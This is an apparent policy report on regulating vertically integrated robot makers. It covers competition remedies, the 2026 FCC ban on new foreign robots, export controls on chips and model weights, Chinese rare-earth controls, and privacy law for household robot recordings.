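Tesla and SpaceX kept their practical ties after the talks ended. Stanciuc puts the first phase of Terafab at $16.8 billion and reports that the plant should supply Tesla's cars and robots as well as SpaceX's computing in orbit. Tesla also sells batteries to SpaceX's AI business and paid roughly $2 billion for its SpaceX shares. Electrek adds that SpaceX's charter does not require Musk to offer SpaceX business opportunities first, and lets him own companies that compete with it.

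Tesla's audit committee must approve any deal above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and it considers whether the terms are at least as good as those an unrelated company would offer. This review protects Tesla's shareholders, but it doesn't help a rival robot maker that cannot get the same chips.

Some competition rules apply only to companies that stay separate. If Tesla and SpaceX agreed to keep Terafab's chips from other robot makers, authorities could challenge the agreement itself. In a merged firm, the same arrangement would be an internal decision, which authorities could challenge mainly if the firm was dominant. American law also forbids one person from being an officer or director of two competing corporations once their competing sales are large enough. This rule could become a problem for Musk if Tesla began to sell AI models or SpaceX began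 to sell robots.

Three main proposals go beyond existing law. One is access duties, which would require a firm to supply rivals with an input they cannot reasonably replace, such as a control model or a set of recordings. These duties would help smaller robot makers immediately, without breaking up the firm. But setting the price is difficult. If it is too low, the firm has less reason to collect data or improve the model, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. An access duty therefore makes sense only after tests like the ones above show that rivals depend on the input. It should also allow the firm to refuse a manufacturer that fails basic safety checks.

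Structural separation goes further and forbids one company to run both businesses. In 1906 the United States Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because they could favour their own cargo. Britain chose a milder form for BT, which must run its network arm, Openreach, as a legally separate company so that rival broadband firms get equal treatment. Separating an integrated firm would give control of the model and the robots to different companies. The robot company could then refuse a bad update, and the developer could withdraw its model from a misused fleet. Separation would also slow the process of turning recorded failures into corrections.

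A separation rule that covered only common ownership would change nothing for Tesla and SpaceX, because they are already separate companies. To reach them, the rule would also have to cover common management, which would mean forcing a founder out of a job. Today's small humanoid fleets and thin evidence of foreclosure do not justify so drastic a step.

Conduct rules, the mildest proposal, would let the firm stay integrated but forbid particular abuses, such as sending rivals updates late or using their confidential plans. They impose little burden while the firm behaves well, but enforcing them requires inspectors who understand release systems, and a firm that controls every record can make a breach hard to prove.

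All three proposals must address a serious argument for integration. When a robot injures someone, an integrated firm cannot blame another company's model or sensors, and it has the money to pay compensation. Inspectors would also much rather deal with one company than with several.

Having one company accountable for both the model and the robots is a good reason not to separate firms by default, but it does not show that integration is necessary. A law can make one company responsible for a fleet even if another company trained the model, and contracts can require suppliers to hand over their logs. Having one accountable party also helps only if somebody can hold it to account, which becomes harder as the firm grows and as its chief executive gets closer to holding a majority of votes.

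Conduct rules are the best option for now. They could begin when an integrated firm first licenses its control model to a competitor, since late updates can't harm competitors before then. An access duty could follow if rivals have no workable substitute. Separation would need stronger grounds, such as repeated breaches that the monitor discovered only after rivals had lost their customers.

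## Controlling trade in robots, chips and models

Import rules determine which foreign robots an integrated firm's customers could buy instead of its own, and export rules determine which machines, chips and models the firm can send abroad. Officials justify both on national security grounds, but the rules address different dangers. Import rules are meant to stop a foreign government from watching or commanding robots inside the country, while export rules are meant to stop it from getting technology it could not easily make. A government therefore has reason to restrict imports of cheap humanoids with poor security and exports of powerful data-centre chips.

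### The ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices that emit radio waves, put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List. Equipment on this list cannot get a new FCC authorisation, and without one nobody can import, market or sell it in the United States. A day earlier, a group of security agencies convened by the White House had determined that relying on foreign robots made American supply chains vulnerable, and that malign actors could use the machines to spy on people or "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC, 2026). The law requires the FCC to list equipment after such a determination and forbids it to do so on its own initiative.

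The notice adopts the agencies' definition, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). An advanced robotic device is a machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move over the ground.
- It works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any docking station.
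- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and includes the weights of AI models.

Almost any modern wireless chip exceeds 200 kilobits a second, so that condition excludes very little. The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots. The FCC confirmed in later guidance that it also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that in August the FCC added that the definition may cover automated guided vehicles, the carts that follow fixed routes through warehouses.

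The ban excludes connected vehicles of any weight, rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It therefore doesn't cover self-driving cars or most of the industrial robots that China makes. The Commerce Department is separately investigating robot imports, and the investigation could lead to tariffs. In comments to the department, the think tank FDD (2025) warned that Chinese industrial robots were becoming a cheap alternative to German and Japanese ones, and that American factories might come to depend on them.

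The listing applies to new models. Anyone can still import, sell and use a model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, including Unitree's G1 humanoid. Updating one is harder, because the FCC requires a new authorisation for changes to listed equipment. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out that without special relief even a security patch would have been unlawful. The FCC granted that relief the same day, allowing producers to send software updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep an authorised robot working until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need a separate waiver.

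The ban therefore allows the humanoid with some of the best-documented security flaws to stay on sale, while blocking a new Japanese model that might be much safer. It is also unclear how the software waiver applies to a new control model that corrects a fault and teaches the robot another task in the same file, because such an update may do more than keep the robot working.

The ban on foreign robots was meant to protect American supply chains, but within three months Intel feared it would disrupt one of the most important. The company asked for a waiver because its robots might not get equipment updates, which could hinder its chip production in the United States, according to Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*. The FCC granted a one-year waiver on 22 October to prevent disruption for Intel's customers, as Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made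 robotic devices* (2026) reports.

Researchers can still import up to 4,000 unauthorised robots of each model for testing and development, but the FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40. The present limit is generous, since 4,000 humanoids would be between a fifth and two-fifths of the fleet Tesla plans for its Optimus Academy. Forty robots would be enough to study a robot's security but probably not to collect training data on a large scale.

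### Working out whether a robot is foreign

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it does not qualify as a domestic end product under the Buy American rules, which were designed for government purchasing. A robot qualifies only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The required share rises to 75% in 2029.

Suppose a firm assembles a robot in Texas from $20,000 of parts. If domestic parts make up $11,000 of that, their share is 55% and the robot counts as foreign. If they make up $14,000, their share is 70%, and the robot counts as domestic now but will count as foreign from 2029.

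| Parts in a $20,000 robot assembled in the US | Domestic share | Until the end of 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 American, $9,000 Chinese | 55% | Foreign | Foreign |
| $11,000 American, $9,000 Japanese and German | 55% | Foreign | Foreign |
| $14,000 American, $6,000 Chinese | 70% | Domestic | Foreign |
| $16,000 American, $4,000 Chinese | 80% | Domestic | Domestic |

Under the FCC's listing, parts from allies count for no more than parts from China. Sidley notes that the listing does not use the Defense Department's own purchasing rules, which give credit for components from treaty partners. With that credit, the robot with Japanese and German parts would score 100%.

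Prices also affect the result. If the firm replaced $3,000 of Chinese motors with American ones at $5,000, domestic parts would account for $16,000 of the $22,000 total. The domestic share would rise from 55% to 73%, even though the robot would cost more and be no safer.

The test also favours firms that make their own parts. It depends on where the components that go directly into the robot are made, regardless of where the materials inside them come from. If an integrated firm uses Chinese magnets to build $5,000 of motors in its own American plant, the full $5,000 counts as domestic, while a start-up that buys the same motors from China gets no credit for them.

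Lawyers disagree about whether the 65% share applies to every robot. The Buy American rules waive the parts test for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are ordinary products already sold in quantity. Tom's Hardware observes that a mass-market consumer robot could therefore need only to be made in America, in which case even the 55% robot might pass. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026), a commentary in favour of the ban, argues that the waiver applies only to government purchases, whereas the FCC's listing governs private sales. The foundation wants the FCC to confirm this, partly because the waiver would favour established producers over start-ups, which could not use it for a first robot that has yet to sell in quantity.

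### Conditional approval

A producer whose robot fails the origin test can ask the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) for conditional approval. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes the application. The producer must disclose its affiliates and joint ventures, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, its directors' nationalities, and any foreign government's influence over it. It must give the origin of the design, the software and every component, name whoever is responsible for software updates, and identify parts that have only one supplier. It must also submit a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States, including planned hiring and investment, and report progress every quarter.

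Applications close on 1 January 2028, and the department's decisions are final. A producer that materially misrepresents the facts loses its approval and can never apply again. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that an application with a heavily Chinese supply chain is very likely to fail, however good the plan. The firm adds that approvals for other listed products have gone largely to companies from the United States and allied countries. A Japanese manufacturer therefore has a reasonable chance, provided it commits to moving production to the United States.

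The application covers what an overseer most needs to know, such as who can change the robot's software after its sale. But only producers that fail the origin test have to apply, so an integrated firm whose robots have 70% domestic parts never has to give the department this information.

### Bans on government purchases

The FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026) confirms that the listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of robots. Several bills in Congress would restrict public purchases or target robots from particular countries, and two of them share the name GUARD Act.

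The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act is section 163 of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July. It would bar the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. It would not cover other mobile robots or private buyers, and the firm expects its practical effect to be limited because the department already faces purchasing restrictions. Congress was still working on the bill on 3 December, when The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that members were considering adding chip controls to it.

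The other GUARD Act, H.R. 9129, concerns the Covered List. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill under which security agencies would review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries. A House subcommittee discussed it in July, days before the FCC listed robots from every country. The FCC's listing removed much of the bill's immediate purpose, although a statute would be harder than the listing for a later administration to undo.

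The American Security Robotics Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, would go further than the defence bill. The radio station WFMD reports that it would stop all federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to foreign adversaries, including through contractors and grants. The ban on operating them would begin a year after enactment. The Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* says the bill is still pending and calls it a meaningful first step.

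These bills and the FCC's listing treat allies differently. A new patrol robot from South Korea needs conditional approval before a shopping centre can buy it, but neither purchasing ban would stop the army from buying it.

### What leaves the country with an exported robot

The Commerce Department regulates exports. If an American integrated firm ships 200 humanoids to a Chinese logistics company's warehouse in Malaysia, the machines, their chips, the model weights stored on board and every later update cross the border under different rules.

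An ordinary humanoid needs no export licence for most destinations. The robots on the department's main control list are specialised, such as those that work around explosives or withstand heavy radiation. Arms export rules cover robots designed for military use. The firm would need a licence for the warehouse robots if the logistics company were on the Entity List, the department's list of restricted foreign organisations, or if the robots were going to an embargoed country.

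The main control on AI chips depends on total processing performance. For a typical AI chip, this is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Jetson Thor, the computer Nvidia sells for humanoids, can do about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second without a shortcut that the rules disregard:

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The main limit on processing power is 4,800, and a chip below it is generally not controlled if the maker does not design or market it for data centres. This helps explain how Chinese robot makers can depend on Nvidia's onboard computers while the United States restricts Nvidia's data-centre chips. The next model may not be exempt, since one only 16% faster would reach the limit. On paper, 200 of the current computers have as much processing power as about 52 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. But stripping robots for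 parts would be a slow and expensive way to build a training cluster, and the computers lack the fast connections it would need.

Model weights are harder to control because anyone who can copy them from the robot has the whole model. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it abandoned the rule that May. The rule would not have covered the robots' control models, which are trained with far less computation. American export law generally does not cover weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download.

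The department can also act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such an order works quickly on a model in the developer's own data centre, because the developer can stop serving it, but it cannot retrieve weights from a robot in Malaysia.

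For an integrated firm, such an order would also affect robots that take instructions from the hosted model. If the Malaysian robots relied on the firm's frontier model to plan their work, they might have stood idle for nearly three weeks. A licence condition could require a simpler onboard model that lets the robots finish a task or move safely out of the way.

Every over-the-air update sent abroad is another export. Most robot software needs no licence, but an update can become unlawful if the US Commerce Department adds the customer to the Entity List after the robots are delivered. Stopping all updates would leave 200 robots working with known faults. The department avoided a similar problem in 2019, when it restricted the Chinese company Huawei but temporarily let American firms keep updating phones that people already owned.

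American export rules contain a standing exception for corrections to software that a firm has already exported lawfully. The corrected software must go to the same customer and cannot do more than the original could. The FCC's waiver for imported robots is similar and has the same weakness, since retraining a control model can repair a fault and add an ability at the same time. An integrated firm could keep a separate repair version of each model for restricted customers, tested to show that the robot drops fewer parts but has learned no new tasks. That would cost money, and firms may prefer to stop supporting those customers.

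### Renting chips across a border

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power in another country, sending its data there and bringing back the trained model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An integrated firm that builds data centres abroad and rents out spare capacity now has to know who its customers are and who owns them. It also has to prove where its exported chips are, which may require on-site checks.

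The rule is likely to restrict frontier models far more than robot control models. One hundred chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could train the 7-billion-parameter control model described earlier in 24 days. Training a frontier model with 10^26 operations would take the same chips about 79 years. A cluster of 100 chips may be too small to count as significant computing power, and a Chinese robot maker could probably get that many within China.

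Chip controls could still slow Chinese robotics indirectly, because restricting the training of general models would eventually affect the robot control models built on them. But Chinese companies already have capable general models, and they collect robot data at home, where no American export rule applies. *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) puts China's public spending on AI data at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, ten to fifteen times the American figure. It also describes warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day only to produce recordings.

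### Magnets and other Chinese parts

China also has export controls, and they affect American robots by restricting the supply of magnets for their motors. A humanoid needs small, powerful motors in its joints, and the best of these use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnets stay strong when hot. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including these two, and for magnets that contain them. Musk said that month that the restrictions had affected Optimus, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets had no military use.

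In October 2025 China announced wider controls, which covered some batteries and battery materials. It also claimed authority over certain foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended these measures the next month, initially for a year, as part of a truce with Washington. The April licence requirements stayed in place, so Chinese officials can still delay an American robot even when every company that handles it is American.

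The US origin test hardly measures this kind of dependence. If the magnets cost $200 of the $20,000 spent on parts, their origin changes the score by only one percentage point, but the robot's joints don't work without them. A firm could reach 99% domestic content and still have to stop production because a licence did not arrive. The application for conditional approval is better here too, since it requires the producer to identify sole suppliers and explain what it would do without them.

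Replacing Chinese parts will take years. In *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (Demaitre, 2026), several American robotics companies report that motors, sensors, power supplies and robot arms come largely from East Asia. They also worry that China will retaliate against the import ban, which it could do simply by processing magnet licences more slowly. A regulator that tightens import rules should therefore find out how many months of magnets domestic producers have in stock. An allied supplier of magnets would reduce the danger, even though its products would earn no credit in the origin test.

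### Whether origin is a good measure of risk

The security case for the ban depends mainly on who controls the updates. A manufacturer can repair an accidental flaw, like the one that exposed thousands of DJI vacuums. But even without a flaw, a government with power over the manufacturer could order it to collect recordings from homes and factories, withhold a repair or switch the robots off. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that storing the recordings in the United States would not solve this, because commands could still reach the robots from abroad, and that acting now costs far less than replacing millions of robots later.

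Industry representatives made a similar argument to Congress. Michael Robbins, who heads the trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, testified that China was repeating in robotics the strategy it had used in drones, and that the humanoid market was still new enough for Congress to act. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that members of both parties agreed. Robbins's association includes companies that compete with Chinese manufacturers, so they may gain from a ban. The comparison with drones may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence from companies that would lose from a ban.

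MassRobotics, a Boston robotics organisation, surveyed 14 companies and found that six expected the ban to help them, six expected harm and two expected no effect. Domestic manufacturers mostly supported the ban, while companies with foreign suppliers mostly opposed it. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the pattern fits the complaint, reported in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, that the ban has more to do with "market protectionism" than security.

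A rule can be motivated by both trade protection and security, and an overseer can judge it by what it covers. The table compares the FCC's listing with a hypothetical rule that would cover robots according to which government could compel whoever controls their software.

| Robot | FCC's origin rule | Rule based on control of software |
|---|---|---|
| New humanoid built in China, with updates from China | Barred | Barred |
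| New Japanese humanoid, with updates from Japan | Barred without conditional approval | Allowed |
| Chinese humanoid authorised before 28 July | Allowed | Barred, or allowed only without remote control |
| Robot built in Ohio from 70% American parts, with updates from China | Allowed | Barred |
| American integrated firm's robot with 70% American parts | Allowed | Allowed, once the firm shows who can send updates |

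The listing handles the obvious case well but the others poorly. The robot from Ohio is the most worrying, because a Chinese company could build a plant in America and keep control of the software, although other federal powers might stop it. None of the robots has to pass a safety test. The listing also protects American integrated firms from new Chinese competitors that might charge half as much. This could increase the American firms' market power, and the listing requires nothing from them in return.

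One argument for using origin anyway is that an inspector can verify it by checking invoices and visiting a factory, while control of software is easy to hide and can change overnight. iRobot was an American company until its Chinese manufacturer took it over, when its vacuums were already in customers' homes. A rule based on control would need regular disclosures and some technical means of checking them. It would also have to cover robots made by a company whose ownership changed after thousands of people had bought them.

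These difficulties are manageable, because the Commerce Department has already written a rule of this type for cars. Its connected-vehicle rule covers certain hardware and software with links to China or Russia, and manufacturers must comply by model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. A similar rule for robots would serve the security purpose better than a count of domestic parts. Until one exists, the Department of War could publish criteria for approving robots from allied countries. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends such criteria for American manufacturers that use allied parts. Congress would have to act to make domestic producers disclose who can send updates to their robots, because a robot that passes the origin test is not on the Covered List.

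## Limiting what robots may record and send back

The American ban on new foreign robots rests partly on the fear that they could spy on people. A robot made in Texas has the same cameras, but the ban doesn't limit what its maker may record. Any limit has to come from data protection and consumer law, which legislators wrote mainly for websites, apps and fixed cameras. These laws give the robot's customer some control over the recordings, but do much less for guests, co-workers and neighbours who never agreed to be recorded.

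### What a robot captures and what has to leave it

The product page for NEO, a household humanoid from the Californian company 1X, lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones, a 5G connection and a memory that retains information about the people the robot serves. Owners give the robot a list of chores and a time to do them, so over a few weeks it could learn when they eat, go out and go to bed. A household robot is also harder to avoid than a doorbell camera because it moves from room to room as it works.

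Most of this information never has to leave the machine:

| Data | Use on the robot | When the firm needs it to provide the service | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Finding objects, avoiding people | When a remote operator or a model in a data centre directs the robot | Pairing what the robot saw with how it moved |
| Sound | Hearing commands | When a hosted language model interprets speech | Improving speech recognition |
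| Room maps | Navigation | When the owner views the map in an app | Building simulated homes |
| Joint and battery readings | Balance | When a part is failing | Learning how much force a task takes |
| Routines | Starting chores on time | Rarely | Predicting what people want |

Some firms already limit the data their robots send back. Amazon stores the home map from its wheeled robot Astro in the cloud, but the map contains no images or video. Boston Dynamics lets customers decide when to send it logs, although logs from its warehouse robot may include camera images, according to its *Stretch Privacy Notice*.

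Training is the main reason to send video continuously. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. A firm that can record its customers' homes therefore saves money and gets data its rivals may lack.

### Remote operators in the home

In late July 2026 the start-up Tau Robotics began sending humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco. A remote operator and an AI system jointly control each robot, and the operator watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Under the company's terms, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, customers cannot refuse recording. Tau trains its models on the footage with faces unblurred, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. If a recording has already been used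 to train a model, Tau will stop using the recording but cannot "un-train" the model. Tau keeps service records for seven years.

Tau has disabled its robots' microphones, promises not to use facial recognition, and keeps the robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Customers can put other rooms or objects off limits. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that the live feed goes only to an operator station in Tau's building, but that staff can open stored video from elsewhere. Tau's licence to use the footage continues after a customer closes their account.

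Tau's business is still tiny. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that it had done only a couple of hundred cleanings and had raised its price from $30 for an hour with one robot to $60 for a weekly visit with two, or $100 for a single visit.

1X was less clear about recordings when it opened orders for NEO. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required buyers to consent to a privacy policy but left the terms of sale until purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covered website visits, payments and marketing, but not the robot's video or sound. Buyers could therefore pay a deposit before they saw binding terms for the recordings. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told The Jerusalem Post that 1X would ask early buyers to let operators look into their homes, because without their data "we won't be able to make the product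 better". Owners would decide when an operator could connect, and could set no-go zones and blur people in the operator's view.

Remote help can reveal much less than this. New Atlas reports that staff at Weave, which makes a laundry-folding robot, take control for corrections of 5 to 10 seconds and collect no sound. If the robot needed twenty corrections a day, a stranger would see inside the home for at most 200 seconds a day.

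### What past leaks have in common

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation of images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken in 2020. One showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent the recordings to a contractor, Scale AI, whose workers in Venezuela labelled objects in them, and some workers posted screenshots in online groups. iRobot replied that the vacuums were development models and that the testers had signed agreements. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* reports that some testers felt they had not agreed to this.

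Reuters reported in April 2023 that Tesla employees had shared videos from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described footage of crashes and of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said their software could show where a recording was made.

In both cases, the people who leaked the images had permission to see them, so encryption would not have prevented the leaks.

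There is less evidence that humanoids send back recordings than some headlines suggest. In a security brief on Unitree's G1, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the robot contacted servers in China every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each message held battery, joint and software readings and, at about 4.5 kilobytes, was far too small to carry video. They call the robot a "trojan horse" but could not confirm that it had sent out sound or pictures. They also measured a transfer rate of about one megabit a second, much more than these messages need. They did not explain the difference, though brief bursts of traffic might account for it.

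Firms have since become more open about training on customers' recordings. In 2024, an Australian broadcaster had to search the privacy policy of the vacuum maker Ecovacs to find that the company could collect photos, voice recordings and maps for research. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* notes that Ecovacs could keep recordings even after customers deleted them in the app. Tau describes the same kind of practice plainly on its website. Its customers know more than iRobot's testers did, but the company still keeps more data about their homes than the service needs.

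Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* now separates safety clips of up to 30 seconds, which Tesla links to a rider's account, from the recordings the company uses to improve its driving software. Tesla again promises that those training recordings are anonymous. An overseer should test that promise, given what employees told Reuters.

### Examining a firm's recordings

An overseer could examine a service like Tau's in five steps:

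1. List the data flows. The firm supplies a diagram, and the overseer runs a robot on a monitored network to see whether the traffic matches it. For Tau, the list would include live and stored video, depth measurements, the robot's own readings, the operator's movements and the service record.
2. Sort the flows by purpose. Tau uses one video to guide the robot, document the job and train its models. An operator needs the live picture for an hour, which is no reason to store it for years.
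3. Set a time limit and a training rule for each purpose. The firm might keep video for complaints for 30 days, and use other footage for training only with separate consent. It would freeze the relevant recordings after an injury.
4. Check the access logs. The overseer picks recordings at random and asks why each person opened them. Tau's operators, supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors can all have access. A labelling contractor with view-only access can still photograph the screen, so the overseer should also look for anyone who repeatedly opens recordings of one home.
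5. Test a refusal. The overseer books a visit under an ordinary name, puts a room off limits, leaves a distinctive poster inside it and later asks for deletion. The poster should not appear in any stored footage, and the visit should not be in the data for the next model.

One successful test proves little. If 60 test refusals all succeed, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful tests, which is more visits than Tau seems to have made in its first three months. For a large fleet, it would be cheaper to search the firm's training records for customers who had refused.

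### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who can be identified in a recording, including visitors. A firm needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. It must collect no more data than the purpose requires and delete it when it is no longer needed. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

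Tau's terms would be hard to defend in Europe. Consent generally has to be freely given, and a customer who cannot get a cleaning without letting Tau train on the footage has little choice. Tau could argue that it can charge so little only because it gets the footage. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's highest court accepted that a firm might, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee to users who refuse extra uses of their data. A European version of the service would probably need to offer a cleaning without training, at a higher price.

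Firms can also rely on legitimate interest, which iRobot cited in a European privacy policy as its basis for developing new products. People then have a right to object, which is useful to a customer with an account, but a dinner guest may not know which company to write to. The same court held in 2025, in a case about ticket inspectors' body cameras, that people must get the basic information when the filming takes place. A robot could comply with a sign or a spoken notice, but a neighbour who passes it on the stairs will be filmed before reading anything.

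Even if a guest objects, staff may struggle to find them in the footage. Tau's promise not to use facial recognition protects guests from being identified, but it also means staff would have to search by address and time. They could not easily find footage of a passer-by who remembered only the street.

European regulators rarely accept that employees who work alongside robots freely consent to being recorded, because they could lose their jobs if they refuse. A warehouse would therefore have to justify its robots' recordings another way, and in some countries negotiate with a works council. Neither requirement protects brief visitors such as delivery drivers.

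The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users, meaning those who own or rent a connected product, access to the data it generates. Users can pass the data to another company, such as a repair firm, but that company may not use it to develop a competing robot. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use data that is not personal. The act's introductory text excludes audio and video content, but it is unsettled whether that covers the pictures a robot takes to navigate. Visitors are not users, so they gain no rights under the act. It could reduce their privacy, since an owner might request recordings in which they appear, though the manufacturer may hand over other people's personal data only if the GDPR allows it.

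### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and its 2023 case against Amazon's doorbell company Ring is the closest precedent for robots. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and used the videos to train software without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

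Deleting a model could cost a robot maker far more than the payment. If the firm had used the recordings to train the control model for an entire fleet, it would have to retrain the model and update every robot. Tau could not defend itself by saying that it cannot remove one visit's data from a model, because the FTC could demand that it delete the whole model.

The FTC would have difficulty showing that Tau deceives its customers, since Tau tells them almost everything. The FTC's power over unfair practices is better suited to protecting visitors. It covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and a guest has little chance to avoid a robot that is already in the room. But the FTC might not consider an unremarkable recording of somebody eating dinner a substantial injury.

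State laws protect particular kinds of data. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026), by an AI governance specialist, argues that these laws rest on sound principles but were designed for websites and apps. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers, and violations carry damages of $1,000 to $5,000. The law protects visitors as well as customers, but it covers ordinary video only if the company scans the geometry of a face. Tau says it makes no face templates, so the law would probably not apply to it.

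California's privacy law gives all state residents, including guests and workers, the right to ask a company to delete their data. It does not let them opt out of having a company train its own models on that data, and it exempts most small companies, probably including one with eight robots. California is stricter about sound, generally requiring everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a robot with live microphones creates a legal risk that one without them avoids.

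Ingold also worries about the federal children's privacy rule, which requires a parent's consent, because a robot cannot always tell a child from an adult. But the rule covers only services aimed at children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. A cleaning service might fall outside it until a labeller marked a figure in the footage as "child". Even if the customer had consented for their own children, the parents of a visiting friend would not have.

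### The conflict between privacy and safety

Ten thousand robots with four cameras each, recording for ten hours a day, would produce 400,000 camera-hours of video daily. Watching it all at normal speed would take 50,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At 4 megabits a second per camera, the video would take up about 720 terabytes a day. A firm that kept everything would hold 146 million camera-hours after a year, compared with 12 million if it deleted footage after 30 days.

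No humanoid fleet is this large yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an industry founder's estimate that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year, but only the low thousands were working. Limits are easier to build in now than after firms come to depend on keeping everything their robots record.

Engineers have good reason to want recordings of rare accidents. Suppose a household robot treads on a child's hand once in a million hours of work. In a fleet that works 100,000 hours a day, this would happen about every ten days. If each robot erased its video immediately, the firm would lose the footage that explains the accident, and other children might get hurt the same way.

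But the firm does not need all 400,000 hours for this, because each robot could keep a short rolling recording and save it only after a collision, a fall, an emergency stop or a complaint. If every robot saved two minutes from each camera for five events a day, most of them false alarms, the fleet would store about 6,700 camera-hours, or 1.7% of the total.

Recording only when a robot detects a problem misses any harm it does not detect. Without triggering a recording, the robot might leave a pan handle over the edge of the stove or put medicine where a toddler can reach it. Finding these mistakes requires recording a sample of ordinary work, preferably in homes that have agreed to it.

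Such a sample could still be large. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a reader poll in which 48 of 870 people were happy for NEO to train in their homes, while 340 called the idea awful. The poll is not representative, but if 5.5% of this fleet's customers also agreed, the firm would get about 22,000 camera-hours a day. Those customers' homes might differ from the rest, for instance by having fewer children, but the firm could pay for access to the kinds of home it lacked.

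### Ways to collect less

Processing data on the robot prevents a leak from the firm's servers, because the recordings never reach them. NEO has a powerful onboard computer, and maps, voice commands and routines are good candidates to keep on it. Robots could also learn locally and send back only changes to the model, although these changes can reveal something about the original data. But engineers cannot examine a failure if the recording stays on the robot, and a service that relies on live operators has to send video anyway.

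Filtering faces before storage would have made the Roomba images less harmful. Shift, a start-up that cleans homes for free if the cleaner can wear a camera, promises to anonymise personal details before processing, according to Superhuman AI. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues found in 2022 that blurring faces in a large image collection reduced the accuracy of recognition models by at most about one percentage point, so robots may lose little accuracy on most chores. Blurring could matter more for a robot that has to tell whether somebody is looking at it.

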